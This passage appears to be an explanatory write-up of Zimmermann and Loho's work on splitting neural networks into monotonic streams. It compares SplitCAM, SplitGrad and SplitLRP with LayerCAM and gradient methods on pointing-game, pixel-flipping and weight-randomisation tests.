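The version of SplitCAM that is best at pointing to the object a person would choose is no better than random scores at pixel flipping. Removing the pixels it ranks highest lowers the logit no faster than removing random ones. Pixel flipping is the more relevant measure of evidence for a label because it tests the effect on the network, and LayerCAM does best at it without any split. On a second network (ResNet18), SplitCAM and LayerCAM scored almost the same in the pointing game, 0.972 and 0.971, and guided backpropagation was clearly better than both at pixel flipping.

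The success in finding objects may also owe little to monotonicity. SplitGrad is a simpler method that uses only the slopes, and its results depend heavily on how much Zimmermann and Loho subtract:

| Amount subtracted | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.401 | 0.889 | 0.956 | 0.947 | 0.898 |
| Pixel flipping | 1.247 | 1.317 | 1.448 | 1.581 | 1.527 |

These figures come from a version with a shortcut for pooling layers that, according to the paper, makes the streams non-monotonic. With nothing subtracted, this version locates objects worse than random scores do. With pooling that keeps the streams monotonic, the pointing-game score without subtraction is 0.641, better than random but far below the ordinary gradient's 0.898. At 0.50, the slopes are a multiple of that gradient. With either kind of pooling, the best results come from values between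 0 and 0.50, probably because the raw slopes contain a large part that depends only on the sizes of the weights and is the same for every photograph, and the subtraction removes some of it.

SplitLRP has a different weakness, which is that its maps barely depend on the network's last layers. When Zimmermann and Loho replaced the weights of VGG16's last three layers with random numbers, the pixel rankings in the maps stayed almost identical, with a correlation of about 1.00. Those layers turn general features into particular labels, so a map that doesn't depend on them can hardly explain why the network chose one label over another. SplitCAM's maps changed much more, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.73.

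Networks trained from the start as a difference between two streams separated support and opposition most clearly. On MNIST, Zimmermann and Loho gave the first stream the image and the second stream its negative, so that the second could respond to missing strokes. For an image of a 3, the first stream's gradient for "3" followed the strokes. The second stream's gradients for "6", "8" and "9" concentrated in the gaps between the arches, where added strokes would make those digits more likely. These networks did not have to be monotonic in the pixels, because their first layers could have negative weights.

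Zimmermann and Loho could not establish the same division between present and missing features in the split versions of VGG16 and ResNet18. They have also worked out how to split networks that multiply activations, as attention and gated units do, but have not yet tested the explanations on transformers.
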